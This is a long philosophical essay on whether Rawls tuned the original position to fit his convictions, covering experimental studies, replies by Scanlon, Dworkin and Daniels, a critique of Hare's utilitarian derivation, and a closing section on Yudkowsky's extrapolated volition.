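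People's answers also depend on what experimenters ask them to imagine. *Moral Decision Making*, a review of research on self-driving cars, describes a study in which people who considered an accident from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position made utilitarian choices, while people shown only the passenger's position were more torn. Paulo and Pölzler report that Aguiar, Becker and Miller compared the veil with two other ways of encouraging impartiality and found that people preferred substantially different distributions depending on the method. The veil made them less impartial than imagining an uninvolved spectator did. Bruner and Lindauer asked people which was more appropriate for judging whether a principle is just, the veil or the spectator. This is a separate question from what people choose, since someone can choose a floor behind the veil and still think the veil is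 a poor way to decide what is fair.

### Subjects and parties

A defender of Rawls can reply that the subjects in these experiments differ from the parties in his original position. Paulo and Pölzler list several differences. Most experimenters hid people's incomes but not their sex, race or religion, and used income to represent every primary good. They also asked people what they themselves preferred, whereas Rawls asks what rational representatives of free and equal citizens would choose. And since the students were dividing money, the experiments did not test whether people would give up political liberty to get more of it.

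The reply is strongest on stakes. Rawls recommends maximin when some outcomes are hardly acceptable and gains above a minimum matter little. One sample slip in *Choosing Justice* paid 60 cents if the group maximised the average and $1.30 if it maximised the lowest income. Losing 70 cents is acceptable, so Rawls had no reason to expect the students to be cautious. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare their method to testing a theory of motion without a perfect vacuum, where the predictions should improve as the air gets thinner. The comparison is sensible, but raising the stakes by a few dollars brings the experiment very little closer to a choice in which people risk slavery or lifelong poverty, which is the kind Rawls's theory concerns.

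Some philosophers would add that ordinary people lack the training to do the thought experiment properly. Paulo and Pölzler answer that philosophers are also influenced by irrelevant things, such as the order in which they read the cases, and that researchers could run the same experiments on philosophers.

Rawls's defender can also say that no experiment tests a normative argument. Rawls never tried to predict how real people would behave, and he later called the original position a "device of representation" for clarifying what we think about fairness. If it only illustrates convictions we already have, a vote by students can't refute it. Paulo and Pölzler object that in reflective equilibrium the device has to do more than illustrate, because the description of the choice is supposed to support the principles. They add that it is a bad illustration if most people who try the thought experiment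 reach another conclusion.

The reply also makes Rawls's claim about rational choice less interesting. A student might understand the four rules, take the veil seriously and still vote for a floor. If Rawls says she reasoned badly, he has to find her mistake, and under several respectable theories of choice she didn't make one. If he says she differs from the parties, he has to name the difference. Perhaps she cares more than they do about gains above the minimum. But then the parties choose the difference principle because Rawls made them care little about those gains, and rationality alone would not have led them to it. Hare had warned that when a philosopher's stated conditions don't settle what people would choose, the philosopher covertly settles it with his own intuitions. Rawls can avoid this by stating the extra condition openly, but then he has to justify it.

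Some of Rawls's premises are also open to experiment. His argument about the strains of commitment, for instance, depends on what people can bear. An experimenter can test a small part of it by checking whether people still accept a rule after it has worked against them. The second round of Weidinger and colleagues' study was a mild test of this, and its result somewhat favoured Rawls.

The experiments are little help in judging whether Rawls tuned his settings, because that depends on his reasons. They bear more directly on Hare's charge that the derivation adds nothing to Rawls's intuitions. If strangers who had never read Rawls kept choosing the difference principle, its defenders could cite support from outside his own judgment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups gave it almost no support. The experimenters had predicted that groups would choose a floor and put that option on the list,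 so one might suspect them of tuning too. But they let the groups propose other rules, and the students, unlike Rawls's hypothetical parties, could prove the prediction wrong.

Hare would still deny that the vote shows that a floor is just. Frohlich and Oppenheimer assume that a principle is a valid principle of justice if people would unanimously accept it under ideal conditions of impartiality. That assumption is itself moral, and the students also brought moral opinions of their own.

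*Justice After Identity* (2026) replaces the human chooser with a large language model. Rawls's chooser doesn't know his own identity, whereas a language model is trained on the words of a great many people with different identities. The paper calls this a "view from everywhere" and examines whether it produces recognisably impartial reasoning about justice. A model has no income class of its own to favour. But its choices would give Rawls little independent support, because its training texts include philosophical arguments about justice. If a model chose the difference principle, we would have to find out whether it had derived the principle from the parties' situation or was repeating what philosophers have written about that situation.

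## Whether the settings have reasons of their own

Rawls never denied adjusting the original position to suit its results. He thought this was legitimate as long as people could also accept the settings on their own merits, and near the end of *A Theory of Justice* he claimed that they could, writing that "each aspect of the original position can be given a supporting explanation." If he was right, Hare could not show that the derivation was worthless just by proving that Rawls had tuned every setting. Similarly, the head teacher changed her weights to help Amira, but ten years of school records supported the new weights.

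### Adjusting from both ends

Thomas Scanlon, in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973), a review with the same title as Hare's, wrote just as frankly that Rawls had "trimmed and shaped" the conditions so that the results would match considered judgments. But he did not think this made the argument viciously circular, because Rawls was trying to connect people's judgments about particular cases with their general ideas about social cooperation, and nobody could tell in advance that the two would fit.

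How much the fit proves depends on how easily Rawls could have produced it. He conjectured that each traditional conception of justice, including utilitarianism, would follow from some choice situation. A utilitarian who could pick any settings he liked might therefore fit his own judgments equally well. Rawls's success is impressive only if he limited himself to settings that people would accept for other reasons. Scanlon imagined someone who rejects perfectionism because of its consequences and then designs the original position to exclude it. He thought this would look "somewhat ad hoc" without an independent rationale for the design.

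Rawls's openness is a better answer to the charge of disguise. His most misleading remark was that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he called this "simply a mistake" and explained that rational choice describes how the parties reason, but that he was not trying to derive justice from rationality alone. The philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé quotes this correction in Revista IDEES and concludes that Rawls meant the original position to illustrate and justify principles he had already formulated, not to discover new ones.

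On that view, nobody can accuse Rawls of passing off moral opinions as logic. But a good illustration of a principle is not evidence for it, so the justification has to come from the reasons for the settings.

### A hand of poker

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), denied that the parties' agreement gives anyone a reason to accept the two principles. He imagined two people playing poker who notice, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first player might point out that the other would certainly have agreed to throw in such a hand if they had discussed it before the deal. Dworkin thinks the reason to throw it in is that doing so is fair and sensible, and that the imaginary agreement only draws attention to the fact that nobody would deny this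 unless he stood to lose.

Sometimes an imaginary agreement doesn't even point to a good reason. The player with the winning hand might have agreed only because he badly wanted a game and the other player insisted. He can reply that he is lucky nobody asked him. Similarly, if the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before he learned it was valuable, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Like the owner on Monday, Rawls's parties lack knowledge that real people have. Rawls therefore has to explain why a talented person should accept principles because she would have chosen them before she knew about her talents.

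Dworkin still found a use for the original position. He called it a halfway point in a deeper theory, and tried to work out what that theory was. A contract gives each person a veto. If the basic aim of politics were to raise average welfare, there would be no reason to let one person block a policy that raised it. If politics rested on a duty to obey God, people's interests would be no guide to their duties. A veto makes sense if people have basic rights that do not depend on any such goal or duty. Dworkin used the veil to identify the right Rawls had in mind. He took this right to be one to "equal concern and respect" in the design of political institutions, because people who don't know their own class or ideals cannot favour them.

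Dworkin largely answers the charge of disguise by stating the moral premise openly. He also answers part of the charge of tailoring, since someone with no opinion about the difference principle could still want institutions to show everyone equal concern. But he concedes that the agreement itself adds no support for Rawls's principles, so their support has to come from the right to equal concern and whatever follows from it.

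The right to equal concern does not by itself lead to Rawls's principles. Dworkin says that one person might think a society respects this right by filling jobs on merit, another by giving everyone the same income, and another by maximising average welfare, with each person's welfare counted on the same scale. He treats the original position as a way to test these views against each other. The test is fair only if its settings do not already favour one of them, so the settings still need a defence of their own.

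Readers may also ask why they should accept the right. Rawls admitted that "none of this is literally argument" when he discussed the basis of equality. Dworkin would test the assumption of such rights by how well it unites and explains our political convictions, so those convictions still matter.

### Where the convictions come from

Weissbord quotes two attacks on this use of convictions, by Peter Singer in 1974 and Richard Brandt in 1979. Singer asked why we should test moral theories against our intuitive judgments when we could just as well assume that those judgments came from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that once helped a group survive. Brandt held that a firm moral conviction has, on its own, no better standing than fiction, and that making such convictions consistent may be no more than a "reshuffling of moral prejudices". He wanted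 people to step outside their own tradition and find out which parts of it they could still justify.

Singer's suspicion is reasonable when we know where a belief came from. A man who finds left-handedness shameful only because his grandparents' church taught it should probably stop treating that feeling as evidence. But calling a view of sex warped already judges it by some standard, which Singer would have to defend. Brandt's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't require each belief to have a shameful history. If all of someone's convictions come from the same tradition, their agreement with one another is little evidence that the tradition is sound.

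According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's followers don't need a controversial theory about why some beliefs deserve special trust, because even his fixed points remain open to revision. But Brandt can reply that people are then revising one prejudice in light of another.

Dworkin answered differently, by comparing Rawls's method to a judge's use of precedents. The judge looks for principles that justify earlier decisions and can guide later ones. She does this because officials owe the public a consistent policy, and she need not believe that the earlier decisions revealed a moral truth. Dworkin thought critics such as Hare had assumed that Rawls treats convictions as an astronomer treats observations, as clues to moral facts that exist independently of us. An astronomer who cannot explain a clear observation should keep it and hope that somebody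 will explain it later. But Rawls lets people set aside a conviction that their principles cannot accommodate, which for an astronomer would be suppressing evidence.

This explains why a government should care whether its principles fit its convictions, but gives an outsider no reason to share those convictions. Officials who sincerely believe that women should not own property could write a clear and consistent code forbidding it. Weissbord makes the related objection that Dworkin expects people to hold their convictions sincerely, and to condemn institutions that offend the deepest of them, but sincerity cannot show that a conviction is correct.

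O'Neil's appeal to a consensus among competent judges would help against the charge of redundancy if Rawls had used only premises that people with opposing politics share. But it does not answer the charge of tailoring, since a philosopher can tailor a procedure to fit a consensus as easily as to fit his own views.

Norman Daniels replied most directly to the charge of redundancy in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979). He argued that in wide reflective equilibrium, moral principles must both fit our moral judgments and have partly independent support from background theories. Rawls's background theories include theories of persons, the role of morality, fair procedures and how societies work. These theories may use moral ideas, but they may not rely on the judgments about rights and entitlements that they are supposed to support.

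For instance, a theory of the person might support giving the parties an interest in being able to change their aims, on the grounds that people often lose their faith, change careers or come to regret what they wanted at twenty. Somebody could accept these facts without having a view on whether free speech should come before income. The facts are therefore a reason for including the interest that doesn't start from the principle Rawls wanted, though they don't show how much the interest should count.

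Daniels's standard is a good one, but Weissbord finds that he relaxes it. Daniels says that we would probably revise a judgment in the background theory if it led us to principles we could not reasonably accept. Suppose a theory of the person led the parties to choose average utilitarianism, and Rawls revised the theory for that reason. The revised theory's support for the difference principle would no longer be independent. Daniels also admits that people may disagree about the background theories as stubbornly as they disagree about justice. He explains what would answer the charge of redundancy but doesn't show that each of Rawls's settings meets that standard, so we have to check them one by one.

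### Hiding one's own place

Rawls denies the parties knowledge of their own places in society because he thinks nobody should tailor principles to their own case. This reason is independent of which principles the parties choose, since it would be just as good if they chose to maximise average welfare. Similarly, a university removes names from exam scripts to stop examiners favouring students they know. If the dean's favourite students then got lower marks, the university would have no reason to put the names back.

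Harsanyi and Hare accepted this setting too, although they were utilitarians. They would hardly have done so if its only attraction were that it led to the difference principle.

The ventilator experiment offers the kind of outside support Daniels wanted. It suggests that knowing their own position biases people's answers, and an experimenter can find that out without deciding who should get the ventilator. We still need the moral premise that principles of justice should not reflect such a bias, but utilitarians and Rawlsians can both accept it.

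Hübner gives another reason for the veil in *Three Remarks on “Reflective Equilibrium”*, which is that the parties could not agree without it. This reason would also hold if the result changed, but it is weaker. The parties could settle their disagreement by letting one of them decide for everyone, so the need for an answer does not by itself justify the veil.

The setting becomes more controversial when it covers a person's convictions about how to live. A landlord's interest in high rents is plainly a bias, but a monk who thinks that prayer is better than gambling believes he knows something true. Scanlon asks why the parties should ignore such facts about what is valuable, if there are any. He finds Rawls's answer in the idea that just institutions must be defensible to each member by what they contribute to that member's good, as the member sees it. Telling a gambler that his taxes support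 a monastery because prayer is objectively better would not meet that condition.

This reason would still hold if the parties chose average utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can measure each person's good from that person's point of view. Scanlon acknowledges that it does not refute the monk, who may reply that the state should promote what is really good for people, whether they see it or not. The setting will seem to him to assume much of the liberal view that Rawls wanted to defend. The setting does not have this drawback in the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi, because neither wants the state to rank ways of life.

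Rawls has an independent reason for hiding class and talent from the parties, so the charge of redundancy fails for this setting. But that reason supports only a thin veil, behind which the parties might choose any of the three societies compared earlier, depending on how they deal with risk.

### Hiding the odds

Rawls also hides how many people occupy each position. Suppose a village of ten houses is choosing a water supply. Private pipes would bring running water to nine houses and leave the tenth with a distant well. A shared tap would give everybody clean water within a short walk. Behind a thin veil, the villagers know these numbers but not which house is theirs. Behind a thick veil, they know only that the pipes would supply some houses and leave others with the well.

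Hübner argues that the thick veil is more impartial. Villagers who know the numbers will use them to pursue their own interests, he says, even though the numbers are the same for everybody, and the veil is meant to deprive them of information they would use that way. He does not appeal to the result here, but his reason would exclude too much. The villagers also use the fact that running water is more convenient than a well to pursue their own interests. If they had to forget everything they could use for that purpose, they could not choose at all. An impartial choice requires them to lack information that lets one person favour himself over another, and knowing that nine houses would get pipes doesn't let anyone do that.

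Rawls's demand for evidence is more promising. A villager who knows that nine houses in ten would get pipes still needs a reason to think he is equally likely to own any of the houses. Someone could refuse to rely on odds without evidence whether this led him to choose the tap or the pipes. But the designer of the choice could provide that evidence by announcing that a fair lottery will assign the houses. Rawls's demand explains how to choose when there is no lottery, but it does not explain why the designer should leave the lottery out.

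A better reason might come from the idea Scanlon used to explain why the parties do not know their convictions. If institutions must be defensible to each person separately, the great comfort of nine other families may be no answer to the family with the well. Hiding the numbers would stop the parties from letting the nine outweigh the one in their calculations. This could be an independent reason for the setting, because someone who thinks justice requires this sort of defence could keep thinking so even if the parties, ignorant of the odds, chose society C by minimax regret.

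It is also very close to the conclusion. A person who already denies that gains to nine families can make up for a loss to one has rejected average utilitarianism, whatever the parties choose. Dworkin made the general point that if we can rule out the less cautious principles as obviously unfair, the argument is complete without the parties. If we can't, then we can't defend the parties' ignorance as merely a way of keeping unfair principles out. He added that the same dilemma arises for each feature of Rawls's two principles.

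A defender of Rawls might answer that it is not obvious what the principle of defending institutions to each person requires, and that the veil helps us see it. That is fair, because the principle does not settle how large a loss to the family with the well would outweigh the benefit of the pipes. But the thick veil doesn't settle this either. It hides the odds, so the parties need another argument to get from ignorance to maximin.

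Hübner says that Rawls's basic contract model allows either known or unknown odds, and that reflective equilibrium is supposed to decide between them by considering the principles that follow from each version as well as the choice situation itself. He thinks the principles and the situation each become clearer in the light of the other. They may, but a reader who doubts the difference principle cannot treat its attractions as a reason for hiding the odds. Rawls's wish to make room for maximin therefore does not help against the charge of redundancy, which is much harder to answer for hiding the odds than for hiding one's place.

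### What a tuned derivation can add

A setting without a fully independent reason may still be useful. Suppose a reader uses the rule from the earlier comparison of societies, which takes the chance of each gain above the guaranteed minimum and raises it to some power. She is sure that society B, with welfare levels of 8, 15 and 25, is more just than C, with 2, 14 and 44. That judgment excludes powers below about 1.6. She is also sure that levels of 9, 12 and 15 are better than everyone having 10, which excludes powers of 3 or more. She has no opinion about whether B is better than A, where everyone has 10. But every power that fits her two judgments ranks B above A, so tuning the rule to the cases she is sure about gives her an answer in a case where she had none.

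The rule could also have exposed a conflict between her judgments. If she had preferred C to B, and also preferred 10 for everyone to levels of 9, 12 and 15, no power would have fitted both judgments. She would have had to give up one of them or the rule. If she had begun with a mild preference for A over B, the rule would have given her a reason to reconsider it.

These benefits still depend on having a reason for the kind of rule she chose. Suppose she had instead refused any society in which a class fell below 9, and chosen the society with the highest minimum whenever no society met that floor. This rule fits both of her confident judgments but ranks A above B. She cannot tell from her judgments alone which rule to extend to the new case, so tuning one has limited benefit.

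Rawls's principles gave guidance beyond familiar convictions about religious freedom and racial discrimination. In his 1990 preface, Rawls wrote that he should have distinguished more sharply between a welfare state and a property-owning democracy. A welfare state helps people who have fallen below a decent standard of living, but it may leave a few families with enough inherited wealth to dominate the economy and, indirectly, politics. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and education widely from the start. Rawls said a welfare state might allow income inequalities that violate the difference principle. That counts against a complaint Dworkin had heard from colleagues and students, especially lawyers, that the theory merely rationalised existing American institutions.

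But Rawls reached this verdict by applying the difference principle, and someone who accepted that principle for another reason could have reached the same verdict without imagining parties behind a veil of ignorance. Dworkin raised the same problem when he asked what the original position could add once the principles and our convictions agreed.

Munoz-Dardé suggests that we need to look at our institutions from a distance because they are unjust and some of their injustices seem natural to us. A woman who grew up in a town where the best school admitted only landowners' children might never have questioned the rule. She might start to if she asked whether she would accept it without knowing who her parents were. Similarly, the poker player's imaginary agreement before the deal doesn't make it fair to throw in the hand, but thinking about it may show him that he objects only because he is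 winning.

### Whether it ever overruled Rawls

If the derivation had made Rawls abandon a principle he was attached to, that would be good evidence that it did more than repeat his opinions. The best opportunity for this was the problem of saving for later generations, but he kept his conviction and changed his assumptions about the parties instead. He gave up his old argument against the slaveholder but never changed his mind about slavery.

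The 1990 preface describes several corrections. In 1973, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found serious weaknesses in Rawls's account of liberty. Rawls revised it for the 1975 German edition, but he was still not satisfied and published a better version in 1982. In that version, he argued that the basic liberties protect the conditions people need to develop a sense of justice and to form and revise their own aims. He also corrected what he called a serious mistake in the argument for the priority of liberty. The principle itself changed too. In a later statement that Munoz-Dardé cites, each person is guaranteed a "fully adequate" scheme of liberties rather than the most extensive one, which the book had guaranteed.

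These changes show that criticism could move Rawls, but the criticism came from Hart, and Rawls does not say that working out what the parties would choose led him to give up a principle. Hare would have noticed that Rawls kept the priority of liberty and found a better argument for it. A defender can call this an ordinary repair, since a mistake in a proof does not show that the theorem is false.

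Rawls came closest to being overruled on the difference principle. In 1990 he said it would have been better to give the parties two separate comparisons. They would first compare his two principles as a whole with average utility, and then with a mixed view that keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunity but maximises average utility in place of the difference principle. Under the mixed view nobody could be enslaved to raise average utility, so the parties lose their most frightening reason for avoiding utilitarianism. Rawls thought his theory would achieve its main aim even if the parties protected only the liberties and fair opportunity. He continued to defend the difference principle, although he thought the case for it was weaker.

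## Whether Hare's own theory passes the test

Hare told moral philosophers to do without moral intuitions because he believed he had worked out how. *Moral Conflicts* (Hare 1978) describes a way of thinking about moral questions that "makes no appeal to intuitions other than linguistic". *Moral Thinking* (1981) argues that this method leads to a form of utilitarianism and needs only "logic and the facts". If he was right, Rawls had no good reason to start from considered judgments. But Hare's argument, like Rawls's, depends on choices about how to set it up, and we can ask whether each choice follows from the meaning of moral words or is a moral premise.

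### From "ought" to utilitarianism

Hare gave an early version of the argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* summarises. Suppose Anne owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. If Ben simply decides to have Anne locked up, we may have no argument to offer him. But if he says that he ought to, he accepts a principle for all creditors, and by that principle Carl should lock him up. Ben is unlikely to accept this. Even if he owed nobody anything, the principle would cover the imaginary case in which he was the debtor.

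The 1981 version has more steps. Suppose Ben's desire for Anne to be in prison has a strength of 3, her desire to stay out has a strength of 8, and nobody else cares.

1. "Ought" is prescriptive. If Ben sincerely says that he ought to have Anne imprisoned, he is telling himself to do it, and he will do it if he can.
2. "Ought" is universalisable. Ben must make the same judgment about every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it. This includes the imaginary situation in which he is in Anne's place and has her preferences.
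3. To judge rationally, Ben must know the facts, including how strongly Anne wants to stay out of prison.
4. He does not really know this unless he now wants, with a strength of 8, to stay out of prison if he were in her place.
5. Ben now has a preference of 3 for prison and one of 8 against it, and he needs a single prescription for both positions. On balance he prefers to leave Anne free, so he can't sincerely say that he ought to imprison her.

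Anyone else who reasons this way will reach the same answer, because the same preferences go into the sum. When an action affects more people, the method selects the option that best satisfies their preferences overall. Ben can still avoid this answer by refusing to make moral judgments at all, which is why Hare continued to deny that facts alone entail an "ought".

Hare did not want people to do this sum before every decision, because only an "archangel", with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, could do it reliably. The rest of us are short of time and inclined to cheat in our own favour, so we need simple principles, such as not lying, and we need to feel bad when we break them. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage. He is sure that he ought to lie to the guards, but he would feel guilty about it, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt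 no guilt. He therefore gives moral intuitions a use in daily life but does not treat them as evidence, because they come from our upbringing and it would be circular to use them to judge whether that upbringing was good.

### The same answer from a contractor and an observer

Hare said in his 1973 review that his theory was formally close to Rawls's. He thought both resembled the ideal observer theory, on which the right act is the one a fully informed and impartial spectator would favour. A contractor behind a thin veil, if he reasons as Harsanyi recommends, gives himself an even chance of being Anne or Ben, so prison is worth (3 − 8) ÷ 2 = −2.5 to him. An ideal observer who cares equally about both values it at 3 − 8 = −5. Hare's prescriber knows that he is Ben, but he must be able to accept his prescription from Anne's position as well, so he also arrives at −5, and all three leave Anne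 free.

The comparison creates a problem for Hare, though, because what a party chooses behind a thin veil depends on his attitude to risk. If Hare's prescriber is in much the same position, something in the meaning of "ought" has to rule out the cautious answers.

The numbers for societies B (8, 15 and 25) and C (2, 14 and 44) can be read as measuring how fully people's preferences are satisfied. A prescriber who imagines himself in each class and adds up the results gets 48 for B and 60 for C, so he prescribes C. Another prescriber imagines the same three lives just as vividly but gives extra weight to the worst one, and prescribes B. He names no individual and would prescribe the same whichever class he belonged to, so he has not broken the rule of universalisability.

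Thomas Nagel made this objection when he reviewed *Moral Thinking* for the London Review of Books in 1982. He pointed out that there is more than one way to combine what a person would want in different circumstances, and that adding up these preferences as though each circumstance were equally probable may not be right even for someone choosing only for himself. Hare says in his 1978 lecture that we can accept only a judgment that does "the best, all in all, for all the parties", but people who prefer B think that B is best, all in all.

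### From wanting to prescribing

Nagel found another gap between what someone wants to happen and what he is prepared to prescribe. A mother on a beach might save her own son from drowning instead of two other children. She may think that any parent is entitled to do this, including the parents of the other two. If she imagines everyone's preferences and adds them up, she may find that on balance she wants the two to live. But she could instead choose her principle by asking what a parent in that situation has reason to do. Nagel says that some answers let people give extra weight to their own concerns, and that someone who gives such an answer is not misusing moral language.

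Hare closes the gap by defining "prescriptive" so that nobody can sincerely say an act ought to be done without preferring, on balance, that it be done. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, argues that ordinary speakers do not use "ought" so strictly. He imagines a bank clerk who has known for years how to rob his bank without being caught but hasn't, because he thinks stealing is wrong. The clerk then loses his savings and takes the money, feeling guilty as he does it. Most people would say that he did what he thought he ought not to do. On Hare's definition, he either didn't really believe it was wrong or could not help himself.

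The clerk would fit a weaker definition, which requires only that a person who thinks he ought to do something has some inclination to do it. But Ben has some inclination to put Anne in prison, so under this definition he could say that he ought to, even though he prefers on balance to leave her free. Hare's argument therefore needs the strong definition. He conceded that people more readily say "I ought" than "I must" while doing the opposite, but said that "ought" has to work like "must" in rigorous moral thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he seems to waver here between describing our language and tightening it. If he is tightening it, he can't appeal to how people ordinarily speak, and he needs another reason for using "ought" his way.

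### Sharing and counting other people's preferences

The step from knowing Anne's preference to sharing it is not obviously about moral words. According to *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992), Hare introduced this requirement in 1981 and defended it as a conceptual truth. He had previously claimed that the logic of the moral concepts supplied every step his argument needed, but he now also relied on the meaning of "I". Hare thought that someone who supposes he is Napoleon already gives some weight to Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo.

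This is hard to believe of every preference. A recovering alcoholic knows from memory how badly he would want another drink if he started again. He understands that craving perfectly well, but he may still want, now, for nobody to give him the drink. Hare could answer that the craving would disappear if the man were fully rational and informed, and so shouldn't count. But then Ben has to share the preferences Anne would have after some improvement, rather than the ones she actually has, and somebody must decide what counts as an improvement.

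Hare left as "unfinished business" the question of which preferences should count. Suppose a man wants to cook bacon in his own kitchen, with a strength of 5. Nine neighbours will never see or smell it, but each wishes, with a strength of 1, that nobody in the street ate pork. If their wishes count, they outweigh his by 9 to 5. Most people would probably exclude those wishes on the ground that what the man eats is none of his neighbours' business, but that is a moral opinion. Hare was inclined to think that a complete theory would give weight to all preferences. This fits his argument better, because a person can hardly put himself fully in someone else's place while ignoring some of their wishes, but it means that the neighbours' wishes would prevail.

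Time raises similar questions. If a preference counts twice when two people hold it for a day, it seems arbitrary to count it only once when one person holds it for two days. But counting by duration may mean that a man who wanted for thirty years to be buried at sea must be buried there, even if he decided last month that he would rather be buried beside his wife. Hare even extended the argument to people who might never exist. He reasoned that if I am glad to be alive, I must prescribe, other things being equal, that my parents have me, and therefore that others like me be born. A person can know how to use the word "ought" without knowing what to say about these cases.

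### The fanatic

In a paper from about 1949, Hare imagined himself as an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp whose commander was about to send sick men to work on a railway. Hare had laboured on such a railway himself. In the imagined case, he would try to make the commander see exactly what would happen to the men, without appealing to anybody's intuitions. After that, he could only "leave him to choose".

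*Freedom and Reason* still allowed such a choice. Suppose Ben believes so firmly in harsh treatment for debtors that he would accept prison himself if he were one. Hare called such a person a fanatic and admitted that he could escape the argument, because he can universalise his prescription if he is willing to suffer under it.

From 1972 onwards, Hare tried to close this escape by treating ideals as preferences. If Ben's belief that debtors deserve prison has a strength of 3, Anne's preference, with a strength of 8, outweighs it, however lofty Ben thinks his belief is. His ideal would prevail only if it were stronger than all the opposing preferences, which Hare considered possible but unlikely. Hare thought that letting one's own ideal override other people's stronger preferences was a kind of egoism.

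That is an attractive way to deal with Ben, but the same rule applies to an abolitionist. His conviction that slavery is wrong goes into the sum according to how strongly he holds it, and so does the slaveholder's belief that slavery is natural. The abolitionist might object that neither belief belongs there. His desire to end slavery is not his reason for thinking it wrong, and he would not think it any less wrong if slaveholders felt more strongly. Hare rejected moral facts, so he could weigh only how much people want their ideals realised. But a policy of settling disagreements by the strength of those wants looks more like a moral premise about fairness than a rule for using the word "ought".

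Hare's revision of his argument also resembles Rawls's treatment of saving for later generations. His earlier argument let somebody escape its conclusion, and he changed it so that the person couldn't. This is some evidence that he tuned the argument to get the result he wanted, although his claim had grown more ambitious over the years, so he was not simply protecting a conclusion he had held from the start.

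### The charge turned on Hare

Nagel concluded that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition into his analysis of moral language". The intuition, which Nagel found in the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, is that I should not prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good. Nagel thought the intuition respectable, but complained that Hare, believing he had derived everything from logic, could not see his most important assumption and so never defended it. Of the three claims in Hare's charge against Rawls, Nagel's complaint is closest to the claim of disguise, though Rawls, unlike Hare, knew that his settings needed defending.

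Nagel also accused Hare of something like tailoring. Hare said he would live by more demanding principles if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. Nagel replied that Hare was fitting his everyday principles to the ordinary person's partiality towards himself and his family, and so letting that partiality override the theory. Hare has a partial defence, since a utilitarian can reasonably avoid teaching principles that people will ignore. But Hare may still have acted wrongly by utilitarian standards when he lived less generously than he could have.

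Hare's writings suggest two replies to the main objection. The first is that he builds nothing into "ought" except its form, and that anyone who changes the word's meaning is no longer asking the question we wanted answered. The second is that the alternative, balancing intuitions, is worse. In the 1978 lecture he remarks that philosophers who do this can always find prejudices to support a solution if they choose their audience carefully, but that liberal examples would not work in a book for South Africa or the Soviet Union.

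Nagel's objection to Hare is awkwardly close to Hare's own objection to naturalists, who define moral words in ordinary factual terms. Hare's *How to Decide Moral Questions Rationally* describes an imaginary country where southerners use "wrong" to mean whatever fails to maximise pleasure and northerners do not. A naturalist has to treat their quarrel as verbal, like the difference between an English solicitor and an American attorney, when it is obviously a moral one. Nagel's example is a libertarian who opposes taxing people to support poor single mothers, and sincerely says that the tax would be wrong even if he were one of the mothers. On Hare's theory, he and a socialist can disagree only if one of them has made a mistake about facts or logic.

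Hare could reply that people often agree about what a word means without seeing what follows from it. Two people can mean the same thing by "prime number" and disagree about whether 221 is prime, until one of them divides it by 13. The libertarian might similarly have failed to think his prescription through. But not every step in Hare's argument is as secure as the division. The libertarian can accept that moral judgments are universal and still reject Hare's way of adding up preferences.

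Lebon suggests a more modest position for Hare, who could say that he has worked out what one set of moral concepts commits us to, and admit that he prefers those concepts because of a moral intuition. Hare would still have a worthwhile theory, but it would rest on the kind of support he refused to accept from Rawls.

### If the derivation fails

In *Scepticism about Intuition*, Lenman (2015) says it is hard to see how anyone who lacks Hare's confidence in logic and the facts could argue about morality without some trust in received opinion. Peter Singer, for example, distrusts most moral intuitions but relies on the thought that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, which he calls a rational intuition. Lenman compares this to calling yourself independent-minded and someone else eccentric for the same trait. If Singer drops some intuitions because he finds others more convincing, he is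 doing what Rawls recommended.

Lenman's point doesn't refute Hare by itself, since Hare claimed to have the alternative that Lenman cannot see. The point applies to Hare once we find moral premises in his derivation.

Even then, part of Hare's argument may survive. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, identifies a problem in the argument and keeps a restricted version that starts from a weaker idea of prescribing, one he hopes everybody can accept. This version does not establish utilitarianism on its own, but Daskal argues that it still puts important constraints on moral judgments and could form part of a longer argument for utilitarian conclusions. Such a constraint can be useful without settling everything. In the debtors example, if Ben has never considered what prison would be like for Anne, asking him to prescribe for her position may change his mind,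 whatever he later decides about adding up preferences.

Even if Hare's own theory fails the test, Rawls still needs an independent reason for hiding the odds from his parties. But the failure would weaken the other part of Hare's charge, that considered judgments have no value as evidence. That claim was easier to accept while Hare seemed able to do without such judgments. If his derivation also needs a moral premise, he has to explain why we should trust that premise and not Rawls's conviction that religious intolerance is unjust. Someone might still find a derivation that needs no moral premise. Until then, Hare can fairly ask which moral opinions Rawls relied on and how much of the result depends on them, but he can't object merely because Rawls relied on some.

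## Tuning an AI's extrapolation of human values

Hare had trouble saying whether Ben should share the preferences Anne has or the ones she would have if she were better informed. A proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses the second kind of preference and applies it to everybody alive. He suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. He did not explain how to build one. Anybody who sets this goal has to define "knowing more" and "reasoning better" exactly, and different definitions may lead the AI to do different things.

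Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. A friend who knows this does not help Fred much by handing him the empty box, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's terms, is what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, and extrapolation is figuring that out.

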